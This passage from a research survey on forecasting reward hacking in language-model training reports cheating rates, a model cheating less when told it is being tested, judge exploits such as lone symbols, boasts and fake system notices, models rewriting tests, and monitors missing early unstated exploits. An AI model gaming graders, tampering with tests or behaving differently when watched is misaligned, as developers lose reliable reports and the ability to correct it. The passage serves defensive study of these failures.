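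The table combines figures from Gray Swan's page and a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
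| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. The range is far too wide to be due to chance, and it shows that frontier models don't have to cheat often on tasks like these, but not how they would behave on much harder ones. Gabor and colleagues suggest that newer models may hack less on a fixed benchmark only because they can solve it, and may now hack on harder tasks instead.

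Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 in an artificial environment designed to tempt it into taking a shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

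On a broader set of such environments, peralice found average cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5, although the two models tie at 4.1% in Gray Swan's results. Opus 5.5 also never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments, so its measured rate depends heavily on the test. When peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with a known flaw in its grading and a target score too high to reach easily, the model exploited the flaw.

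## Which flaw of an AI judge is exploited first

A grader usually has several flaws, so a forecaster who has found them still has to predict which one a policy will learn to exploit. Researchers have tested this most directly on judges, language models that grade another model's outputs.

### Why language models grade answers

To train a model on mathematics, developers can use a program that compares its final answer with a reference answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that popular programs hardly ever accepted a wrong answer but rejected 14% of correct ones on average. They tend to reject correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours", and they rejected more correct answers from stronger models. A language model can often recognise that two expressions mean the same thing. When a small language model was added to re-check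 the answers that the program had rejected, the trained model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%.

AI judges often accept responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge kept marking them correct, although it had a reference answer to compare them with. The researchers then tried ten such empty responses on a range of judges. On a broad set of questions, Llama 3 70B accepted "Thought process:" 73% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 29% and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.5%. Some judges even accepted a colon or a blank space.

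Those judges are now old, but newer ones are not always better. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) gave fixed wrong answers to two judges released that year. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone "{" as correct on 84.7% of 471 mathematics problems, while Qwen3.8-27B never accepted it.

We cannot predict from a judge's known flaws alone which of them a policy will exploit, or whether it will exploit any. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge on examples of grading, which made it more accurate. A policy trained against this judge began to exploit it after about 450 steps, by answering with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. The original judge had also accepted many empty answers in tests, but the policy trained against it did not exploit this flaw. The researchers suspected that their policies were too weak to do so.

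### How often an exploit earns reward

Lyu and colleagues start from the fact that a judge can reward only what a policy produces. An exploit's *propensity* is how often the policy produces it before training against the judge begins, and its *false-positive rate* is how often the judge accepts it as correct. Multiplying the two gives the exploit's *exposure*, the rate at which it earns reward at the start. The study expresses exposure as a number of rewarded responses per training step:

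exposure = responses per step × propensity × false-positive rate.

Suppose a policy produces 256 responses per step and has two exploits: boasting that its advanced algorithms have confirmed the answer, and writing an empty proof, which claims that certain theorems prove the answer correct but never applies them. If the policy boasts 4% of the time and the judge accepts 61% of boasts, boasting earns 256 × 0.04 × 0.61 ≈ 6.2 rewards per step. If it writes empty proofs 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of them, they earn 256 × 0.01 × 0.90 ≈ 2.3. Boasting should therefore become common first, although the judge accepts a larger share of empty proofs.

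### Fourteen exploits and seven judges

To test this, Lyu and colleagues collected 14 families of exploits, 13 from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. The families include boasts, empty proofs, lone symbols, gibberish, orders to the grader and fake system notices. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Left alone, this policy cheated in these ways in only 19 of its 174,760 answers. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, they would have earned less than 0.03 rewards per step, too few for a short training run to reinforce.

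The researchers therefore raised the propensities by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with exploits. Each family of exploits made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three starting policies so that every family had each share once. This separated propensity from the false-positive rate, since the two might otherwise be correlated if a judge happened to give high scores to the formats a policy used most.

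The researchers then trained these policies against seven judges. At each of 300 steps, the policy answered 32 problems eight times each, and the judge's verdict was the only reward. A separate program checked correctness without affecting training. The researchers counted an exploit as established when the share of test answers that were wrong, used the exploit and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two successive checks.

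Of the 36 main runs, 24 used four core judges, on both hard and easy problems. Nine used three other judges, held back to test whether the results would carry over. The remaining three were controls without seeded exploits.

### The exploits that won

An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. That exploit had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 runs it had neither, so a forecaster could have identified it only by combining the two factors. None of the control runs led to exploitation.

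Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before ten further runs. In four of them, a rule rejected one exploit, as a developer might do to patch a known flaw. In the other six, the starting policy had learned only two exploits, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The table shows how often each kind of prediction identified the first exploit to take hold.

| Basis of the forecast | Main runs with exploitation | Runs with one exploit blocked | Runs with two seeded exploits |
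|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 3 of 4 | 6 of 6 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 6 |

The last two columns exaggerate the weakness of the simpler forecasts, because the researchers chose runs in which those forecasts would disagree with exposure. But that choice also made the runs a severe test of exposure. In two of the two-exploit runs, the policy boasted about 2.1% of the time and wrote empty proofs about 0.5% of the time. The judge accepted 61% of the boasts and 90% of the proofs, and boasting won both runs. In another two runs with the same judge, the exploits were empty proofs and fake system notices. The policy produced slightly more notices, but the judge accepted the proofs three times as often, and the proofs won.

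In each of the six contests, the favourite had more than twice the exposure of its rival. The researchers had abandoned another pair of exploits because small errors in measuring propensity could have reversed the forecast. The results therefore support using exposure to identify a clear favourite, but they provide little evidence about close cases.

The results also don't show that multiplying the two factors is exactly the right way to combine them. Giving propensity about half as much weight as the false-positive rate, or about one and a half times as much, would also have ranked every main-run winner first. The 12 runs came from only three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. But when the researchers counted each starting policy once, including those from the two-exploit runs, exposure still predicted the winner correctly for all nine, compared with two for the false-positive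 rate and four for propensity.

Exposure also helps to explain the puzzle that Huang and colleagues left. Lyu and colleagues used the same pair of judges and found that the fine-tuned one accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on 13%. The earlier tests averaged over many kinds of empty symbol, so the judges looked more alike, with acceptance rates of 29.5% for the fine-tuned judge and 23.6% for the original. But a policy is rewarded for the particular strings it writes, and a judge's acceptance rate for one string can differ from its average for that family of strings by up to 67 percentage points.

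In the main runs, no exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. On hard problems, policies from all three starting points exploited the fine-tuned judge, but policies from only one exploited the original judge. That starting point was also the only one where any exploit's exposure against the original judge exceeded 1.92. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers, so a developer who chose the more accurate judge would have chosen the one that was easier to exploit.

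Blocking one exploit often just led to another. In the two runs where the rule rejected the exploit that had previously won, a different one took hold only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had. A broader repair may work better. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned judges on 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers. On their broad set of questions, these judges accepted each of the ten empty answers at most 0.2% of the time, though the added examples included none of the ten. But *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that nobody had tested this repair during training. It also describes another team that taught its judges to reject known strings, yet a new search found strings that those judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

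### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All 12 main runs with exploitation used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, some exploits did not take hold despite exposures as high as 9.4. The difference comes from how GRPO, the training method, turns rewards into changes to the policy.

GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, here the eight answers to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's own reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group vary. The result is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the group and each acceptance earns 1 point, an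 accepted answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*)).

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones. The formula gives √3.5, or about 1.87, for an acceptance rate of 0.2 and about 0.70 for a rate of 0.64. An accepted exploit therefore gets about 2.7 times as much reinforcement on a hard problem as on an easy one, because most of the competing answers to a hard problem have failed.

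Rejections matter too. A rejected answer has an advantage of −√(7*q* / (8(1 − *q*))), which is about −0.47 on hard problems and −1.25 on easy ones. For boasts that the judge accepts 61% of the time, the average advantage is

- 0.61 × 1.87 − 0.39 × 0.47 ≈ 0.96 on hard problems, and
- 0.61 × 0.70 − 0.39 × 1.25 ≈ −0.06 on easy problems.

Training would thus strongly encourage boasting on hard problems and slightly discourage it on easy ones, even if its exposure were the same on both. In general, training reinforces an exploit only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers.

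Dividing by the standard deviation accounts for little of this difference. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the division gives extra weight to both the hardest and the easiest problems. Without it, an accepted answer's advantage would be 1 − *q*, which is 0.8 on hard problems and 0.36 on easy ones. The ratio would still be 2.2, so most of the difference comes from comparing each answer with its group.

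The experiment supports this explanation but does not completely isolate the effect of difficulty. Lyu and colleagues had 12 pairs of core runs that differed only in the set of problems. In 7 pairs, an exploit took hold only in the run on hard problems, and in no pair did one take hold only in the run on easy problems. But the two sets also drew on different sources in different proportions. The same difference in acceptance rates appeared among problems from a single source, but the researchers did not train on a single-source set.

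The formula also suggests a better score than exposure. If *p* is an exploit's propensity, FPR its false-positive rate and *q*₀ the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts, the expected-advantage score is

*p*(FPR − *q*₀) / √(*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)).

In the core runs, expected advantage ranked a randomly chosen exploit that took hold above a randomly chosen one that did not 99.3% of the time. The figure was 97.4% for exposure, 93.7% for the false-positive rate and 84.7% for propensity. Expected advantage did better mainly because it gave lower values to exploits on easy problems, where ordinary answers offered more competition. The high figure for the false-positive rate also means that testing the judge alone can reveal most of the dangerous exploits, even if it often fails to identify which will come first.

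Expected advantage identified no more winners than exposure did. Exposure failed once, in a run with a blocked exploit, where fake system notices had the highest exposure but never took hold. The judge accepted 30% of the notices and 26% of the policy's ordinary answers, so the notices had almost no advantage. Expected advantage correctly ranked the notices lower, but it ranked empty proofs highest, and the actual winner was boasting.

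### How another exploit can overtake the winner

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it becomes out of date as training changes that policy. In four of the two-exploit runs, the exploit with the lower exposure had the higher false-positive rate. In three of those four, this exploit took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps after the other one and had replaced it by the end of training.

The advantage formula explains why. Suppose boasting has spread until it fills nearly every group, and the judge accepts 61% of boasts. The average acceptance rate is then also 61%, so another boast has an expected advantage of zero. An occasional empty proof, which the judge accepts 90% of the time, has an expected advantage of about 0.56. Boasting has raised the average that other answers must beat, so only an exploit that fools the judge more often can still gain.

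The policy must also still be producing that exploit in its answers. In the fourth run, the policy had stopped writing empty proofs by the time they would have earned more reward, so it kept boasting. Across all the experiments, a later exploit took hold in six runs, and each time it had a higher false-positive rate than the first one. The false-positive rate therefore matters more for predicting what a policy will do by the end of training than for predicting which exploit comes first, but only for exploits that the policy is likely to keep producing.

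### What an audit of exposure can miss

A developer can calculate exposure only to exploits that are already on a list. The 14 families were already known, and Lyu and colleagues warn that larger policies may find others. Lyu and colleagues tested one small policy for only 300 steps, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

A further limit is that the seeding shows only that raising propensity can cause exploitation, not how often ordinary training data would raise it that far. Huang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter policy began answering with "{" without any seeding, after a longer run, and an audit of the starting policy might easily have missed this. In the audit by Lyu and colleagues, even an exploit that never appeared in 4,000 sampled answers could have had an exposure of up to 0.19, enough for about one reward every five steps. Exposure can also suggest roughly how soon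 an exploit will take hold, but *SimHack* (2026) argues that this depends on the whole training recipe, not the starting policy alone.

Chance also matters. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which training collapsed for five of ten random seeds, mostly because the policy settled on giving empty answers. In such a case, one can at best forecast the odds of collapse. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, as Lyu and colleagues did, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to other models.

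### Exploits that accompany good work

Exposure does not measure how much damage an exploit will do. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied this using arithmetic problems and a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a chosen word. With a sound checker, the policy learned to solve 85.6% of the problems. When the word was "Certainly", the policy began its answers with it but continued to reason properly, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the policy wrote code and invented the output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

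Egashira and colleagues found that the difference depended on whether answers containing a phrase were usually better or worse than average before training. Common phrases caused a collapse if they accompanied bad answers and usually led to a plateau if they accompanied good ones. Rare phrases tended to die out if they accompanied bad answers but could spread if they accompanied good ones, because training reinforced them along with the correct work. An exploit with low exposure can therefore grow even when the judge's mistakes contribute little to its growth.

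A checker's overall error rate was a poor guide to the results of training against it. One checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct one, on either side. Another accepted them on one side only, so it made fewer mistakes at the start, but training against it led to worse results, probably because it pushed the policy towards consistently overestimating or underestimating. Random errors, by contrast, give a policy no consistent mistake to learn. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and the policy still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without the errors.

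### Judges that use rubrics

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no single correct answer, so developers often give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a good response should meet. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately biased such a judge by adding half a point to its score whenever a response had a certain feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. They tried each bias on instruction-following tasks and health questions, using a policy with 4 billion parameters.

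The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight cases. To explain the timing, the researchers calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 training steps. A ratio below 1 means the feature was less common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
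| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Features that accompanied good work generally took hold sooner, which agrees with what Egashira and colleagues found for rare phrases. This is weaker evidence about prediction than the exposure experiments provide, because there are only six cases and the odds ratio uses data from the training run itself. The remaining two cases suggest that propensity also matters. The policy did not learn to add blessings when following instructions or to use the fixed format for health questions, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it rarely produced either in those settings.

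An exploit can also be hard to perform. When explicitly asked for each feature, the policy produced the fixed format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the others. The format also spread slowly once hacking had begun. Its share of high-scoring responses took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, and changing the size of the bonus made little difference.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judges' natural mistakes instead of adding biases. They trained policies against either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and asked three frontier models to check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. On medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training against the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with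 the stronger one.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in similar proportions: they accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, treated something as stated when it was at most implied, or accepted a related point in place of the one required. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the mix was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A developer could therefore have predicted the later mix from an early sample of mistakes.

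Unlike in the mathematics runs, no single exploit displaced the others. This may be because a rubric rewards many criteria separately, so one phrase cannot satisfy them all. The three categories are also broad and could hide changes in the policy's exact wording.

A policy can also exploit the rubric even if the judge applies it correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared medical answers from a policy trained against the stronger judge with answers from the original model. The three frontier models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

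Someone who had added up the rubric's weights could have expected this. Criteria that rewarded a response for including something made up 90.2% of the total weight, while those that checked accuracy or penalised unwanted content made up 8.6%. The researchers did not retrain with different weights, so they have not shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

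## When exploitation sets in during training

To judge how long training can safely run, a developer needs to know which exploit will come first and also its onset, the training step at which it becomes common. Studies define "common" differently. Lyu and colleagues used a rise of 5 percentage points in accepted wrong answers, while others use a threshold of 25% or 50% of responses containing the exploit, so onset steps can be compared only within a study.

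### Simulating a training run

*SimHack*, an October 2026 paper by Junwei Deng, Alex Bie and Natalia Ponomareva, describes a simulator that predicts the onset of hacking in a training run without carrying out that run. Onset is the first step at which at least half of the responses are hacks. The models, versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters, write solutions to programming problems. In one setting, the prompt mentions but does not show the function that will test the solution, so the model can supply its own easy test. In the other, passing the examples in the question earns full reward, so the model can hard-code their answers.

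The simulator ignores the network's weights. For each problem it keeps only three probabilities: that the model solves it, that the model hacks, and that the model does something else. Each simulated step has three parts:

1. The simulator takes the problems scheduled for that step and draws imaginary responses from their current probabilities.
2. It compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same problem, much as GRPO does.
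3. It uses these comparisons to adjust the probabilities for every problem, including those it did not draw.

The adjustment uses log-odds, the logarithm of one probability divided by another. Let Δ be the amount by which training has so far shifted the log-odds of hacking, relative to "something else", on one problem. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

new Δ = Δ + ρ(*A*Δ + *b*),

where ρ reflects the learning rate. *A* strengthens or weakens the shift that training has already produced, and *b* adds a new one. Solving the problem has its own Δ and follows the same rule.

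The simulator calculates *A* and *b* from the responses it has just drawn. For each problem, it has learned how strongly hacks and correct answers on that problem affect other problems, and how strongly those on other problems affect it. A rewarded hack on one problem can therefore make hacking more likely on another.

Log-odds help to explain why hacking can seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a model hacks 1% of the time. Raising the log-odds of hacking by 2 takes the hacking rate to about 7%, and raising them by another 2 takes it to about 36%. The second increase in log-odds is the same size as the first, but it is much easier to notice because it adds about 29 percentage points to the hacking rate rather than 6.

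### How accurate the simulator was

The researchers collected 325 training runs covering 33 recipes. A recipe consists of the starting model, the order of the problems, the number of responses per problem, the learning rate and other settings. For the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of one recipe with the smaller model, then predicted when exploitation would begin for eight recipes with the larger model. They compared these forecasts with five real runs of each recipe, and tested forecasts based on five other real runs in the same way.

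| Basis of the forecast | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

A simulation can forecast the median onset better than five real training runs. Onset varies so much between runs of the same recipe that five give a poor estimate, whereas the simulation can include 100 runs. A forecast based on many more real runs would probably be better than either.

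One recipe with a low learning rate also makes the errors look smaller than they should, because both forecasts for it were exactly right. Presumably hacking never reached half of the responses under that recipe, in which case the study records the last step as the onset. Without it, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. A cautious developer would find it more useful to know the step by which a fifth of runs would have reached onset, but the simulator was hardly better than the real runs at predicting this.

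Its main practical use is to compare training recipes. The researchers designed several problem orders by hand, chose four that did well in simulation, and used them in real training. Exploitation began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders of the same problems, and the model solved slightly more problems legitimately before then. The researchers had already designed these orders to delay exploitation, so the improvement is not due to the simulation alone. The loophole was still there, so the new orders delayed exploitation without removing the risk.

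Training on easy problems first, as developers often do, led to hacking earlier than many other problem orders did. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct answers compete with the hacks. That fits the judge experiments, in which policies exploited judges only on hard problems. Sampling more responses per problem also made hacking start earlier, probably because rare hacks turned up sooner.

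### Why the starting rate is not enough

*SimHack* reports that a policy that hacks more often at the start can take longer to reach onset. This seems to contradict Lyu and colleagues, who found that the number of steps to onset roughly halved with each doubling of exposure, the rate at which an exploit earns reward at the start. Their finding covers the first exploits to take hold in their 12 main runs with exploitation.

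The two findings are compatible. Suppose that an exploit takes hold once training has rewarded it *R* times. Then, roughly,

onset = *R* / exposure.

This overstates the number of steps, because rewards arrive faster as the exploit spreads, but it shows what each study varied. Lyu and colleagues used the same small model, learning rate and number of responses throughout, and exploits took hold only on hard problems. *R* therefore varied only moderately across exploits, from 234 to 804 rewards before onset, and exposure explained most of the differences in timing.

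The simulator experiments varied the recipe by design, which also changed *R*. If *R* is 400 under one recipe and 1,200 under another, a policy with an exposure of 4 reaches onset at step 100 under the first, while a policy with an exposure of 8 reaches it later, at step 150, under the second.

Even a modest change can shift *R* or how fast rewards accumulate. When Lyu and colleagues seeded two exploits instead of 14, exploitation began at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step, though still within the ranges they had recorded in advance.

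Prime Intellect, a company that provides AI training tools, ran an experiment that shows both effects. Its *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest, with a hidden bonus for using a particular word.

| Bonus word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half of stories contained it |
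|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

Rarer words took longer to take hold, but not in inverse proportion to their frequency. "Forgotten" was 25 times as common as "copper" but took hold only about four times as fast. The relationship that Lyu and colleagues found may therefore apply only to their setting or to a limited range of exposures.

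In another experiment, Prime Intellect kept the bonus word ("silver") and the prompts the same but changed how the model earned its ordinary reward. When the model had to pass every check on its writing, which it almost never did, "silver" spread to half of the responses in 38 steps. When it earned partial credit on seven checks and could improve steadily, this took 77 steps. The model used "silver" at the same rate at the start of both runs, but in the second it could also earn more reward by writing better.

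Results from CATCH, a 2026 set of coding tasks with built-in loopholes, support the same conclusion. Lyu and colleagues report that a model's initial propensity to hack and the difficulty of earning reward both affect when hacking emerges.

### When honest work improves fast enough

Starting rates may not even determine whether exploitation sets in. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) considers a model that must say whether a program has a bug. If the model reports a bug, it must supply an input, and it earns *r* points if that input makes the program fail. If it calls the program correct, it earns *b* points without any check, so it can always earn *b* by bluffing.

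Let *p* be the share of the model's inputs that work, *r* the reward for a working input, and *b* the reward for a bluff. On a buggy program, honesty earns more than bluffing on average if *pr* is greater than *b*. For one coding model, *p* was 0.735, so if a bluff earned 1 point, a working input had to earn more than about 1.36.

Bottman and Oblomkov did most of their experiments on logic puzzles with the same structure. In four runs, *pr*/*b* was 0.95, which slightly favoured bluffing. The model became less honest at first, but practice made its honest answers more likely to pass the check. It recovered in all four runs and ended up giving the honest verdict on 68–85% of the puzzles where bluffing was possible.

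In four control runs, the grader rewarded honest verdicts at random, at a rate equal to the model's initial success rate. Honesty therefore had the same average reward at the start as in the other runs, but getting better at it did not increase the reward. All four control runs collapsed into bluffing. Both groups began with the same policy and average rewards, so a forecast based only on these could not have distinguished them.

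A forecast that allowed for improvement did better. Before three runs on harder puzzles with a ratio of 0.92 had finished, Bottman and Oblomkov gave each a 4–13% chance of recovering within 160 steps, and none did. They also found that rewarding honesty too heavily backfired. At a ratio of 3, two coding models called about half of correct programs buggy.

### Where the starting rate comes from

Developers can accidentally raise a model's propensity to use an exploit. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked models to combine a set of numbers to reach a target. The model wrote its answer in one file, a second file tested that answer, and the model could edit both. If the model rewrote the test to accept everything, the false-positive rate was 100%, so only its propensity to do this limited the exploit.

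Only two of eight ordinary models learned to cheat when trained directly on the puzzle with reinforcement learning. The researchers then prepared the others with about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every example that passed the test, as developers commonly do, including the cheats, which made up about 1.2% of the set.

After preparation on the contaminated data, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B almost never cheated at first, but cheating began within 100 steps of reinforcement learning and peaked at 80–90%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero after the same preparation, so the contaminated data made cheating possible but not inevitable. When the researchers removed the cheats from the data before preparing Qwen2.5-7B, it hardly cheated during reinforcement learning and solved more puzzles than in any other condition.

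Khalifa and colleagues varied the proportion of cheats by preparing three smaller models with sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. All three models began cheating latest with the 5% set. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a cheating rate of about 80% with each of these sets, compared with less than 20% with the original set, in which 1.2% of examples were cheats. The 5% set contained only 100 cheats and the original set nearly 190, so the proportion of cheats seems to have mattered more than their number.

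The examples may also have taught the model how to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which discovered cheating without examples, instead changed the target to a number it could reach. The two models also differ in size, so the examples may not explain this difference.

Developers also use this effect to teach good behaviour. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that rarely declined to answer when it didn't know something. The team first fine-tuned it on examples in which about two thirds of the responses declined, because reinforcement learning could not reward a behaviour the model hardly ever produced.

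### Warning signs during training

A developer can also look for warning signs in checkpoints before hacking becomes common. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (PRIME), Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against incomplete tests with three loopholes. The model could return an object that compares as equal to any other, exit the program early, or interfere with a file that configures the tests.

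At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether it would pass the tests and, if so, how it could pass without solving the task. Two other language models scored the replies from 0 to 5. The model developed these abilities in a consistent order.

| What the model did | Step at which it passed the researchers' threshold |
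|---|---|
| Told correct solutions from incorrect ones | 27 |
| Predicted what the tests would accept | 47 |
| Explained how to exploit the difference | 103 |
| Hacked in at least 25% of responses, at two checks in a row | 164 |

To turn this into a forecast, Beigi and colleagues took solutions that passed the flawed tests but failed sound ones, and calculated the share on which the model showed all three abilities. They then grouped 200 checkpoints from before onset by this share and by current hacking rate. The table shows each group's average hacking rate 20 steps later.

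| Score | Current hacking rate below 5% | In between | 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Medium | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Models that looked honest but had a high score went on to hack more (37%) than models that were already hacking fairly often but had a low score (25%). The score therefore helps predict later hacking beyond what counting hacks can. But checkpoints from the same run are not independent, and the score rises with training, so it may partly reflect how far training has progressed.

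At about step 180, when the model was hacking in 40% of responses, the researchers copied it and continued training the copies under different conditions. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the model moved to the remaining one, which accounted for 85–91% of its hacks after 60 steps. Its ability to explain that loophole rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the loophole did, so the probes gave some warning of which exploit would come next.

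Training another copy on sound tests cut hacking from 40% to 3%, but its score stayed at about 0.73. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests, hacking reached 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Beigi and colleagues take this as a sign that the ability to exploit the tests had survived. Hacking may also have returned faster because it had never fully stopped. On the exposure account, starting from a 3% hacking rate would shorten the wait even without a hidden ability.

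EleutherAI researchers tried to estimate the rate of exploits too rare to observe by ordinary sampling. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-OSS-20b on exploits with the reasoning left out, and had the copy write its own reasoning. They then gave the opening words of this reasoning to the original model and counted how often it went on to produce an exploit. To correct for supplying these words, they weighted each exploit by how likely the original model was to write them, relative to the copy. If the original was 10,000 times less likely to write them, the exploit counted as one ten-thousandth.

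The estimates were far too low at first. At the first checkpoint, the method gave a rate of 3 in a billion, when the true rate was about 3 in 10,000. The opening words steered the model towards deliberate exploits, but most early exploits looked accidental. Three of the four exploits observed at one early checkpoint involved no reasoning about cheating, compared with only 17% at a later checkpoint.

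Beigi and colleagues saw a similar change. At step 40, their model's reasoning treated 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions. By step 200, that share had fallen to 14%. A monitor that looks for stated intentions to cheat could therefore miss the first exploits.

The trend in EleutherAI's estimates was more useful than their level. The trend over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated six types of exploit that later exceeded a 10% rate from ten cases that did not. But EleutherAI acknowledges that this test was easy, because eight of those ten cases came from a model trained on unrelated material. The prompts also hinted at the loopholes, and the training used written examples of exploits instead of reinforcement learning.

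### What a forecaster must already know

Each method depends on information that a developer may not have.

| Method | When it gives a forecast | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (Lyu and colleagues) | Before training | A list of exploits, the judge's acceptance rate for each, and samples from the starting policy |
| Simulation (*SimHack*) | Before the run in question | An automatic way to detect hacks, completed runs on the same pool of problems, and the starting policy's behaviour on each problem |
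| Probing checkpoints (Beigi and colleagues) | During training | Solutions that pass the flawed tests but fail sound ones |
| Guided sampling (EleutherAI) | During training | Written examples of exploits and access to the model's probabilities |

The simulator's ten small runs use about as much computing time as three runs of the larger model, so the simulator saves time only when a developer compares several recipes. The simulator also needs good estimates of the starting probabilities. For the setting with the hidden test, the researchers sampled 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, about a million in total, whereas an average training run produced about 60,000.

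Above all, somebody must already have identified the exploit or be able to detect it. The simulator would classify an unfamiliar hack as "something else", a category that is assumed to have no influence on later behaviour. Its forecast would therefore omit the exploit's growth, even if training was rewarding it.

A developer who can detect an exploit could also penalise it during training. Khalifa and colleagues tried this, and cheating fell below 20% while the model kept improving at the puzzle. Their exploit was easy to detect because comparing the files before and after reveals any tampering. *SimHack* warns that penalties based on a less reliable detector may teach a model to hide its hacks. Forecasting helps in such cases because a developer can use the detector to choose a safer recipe without giving the model a reason to evade detection.

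## What the classifications and theorems predict about these cases

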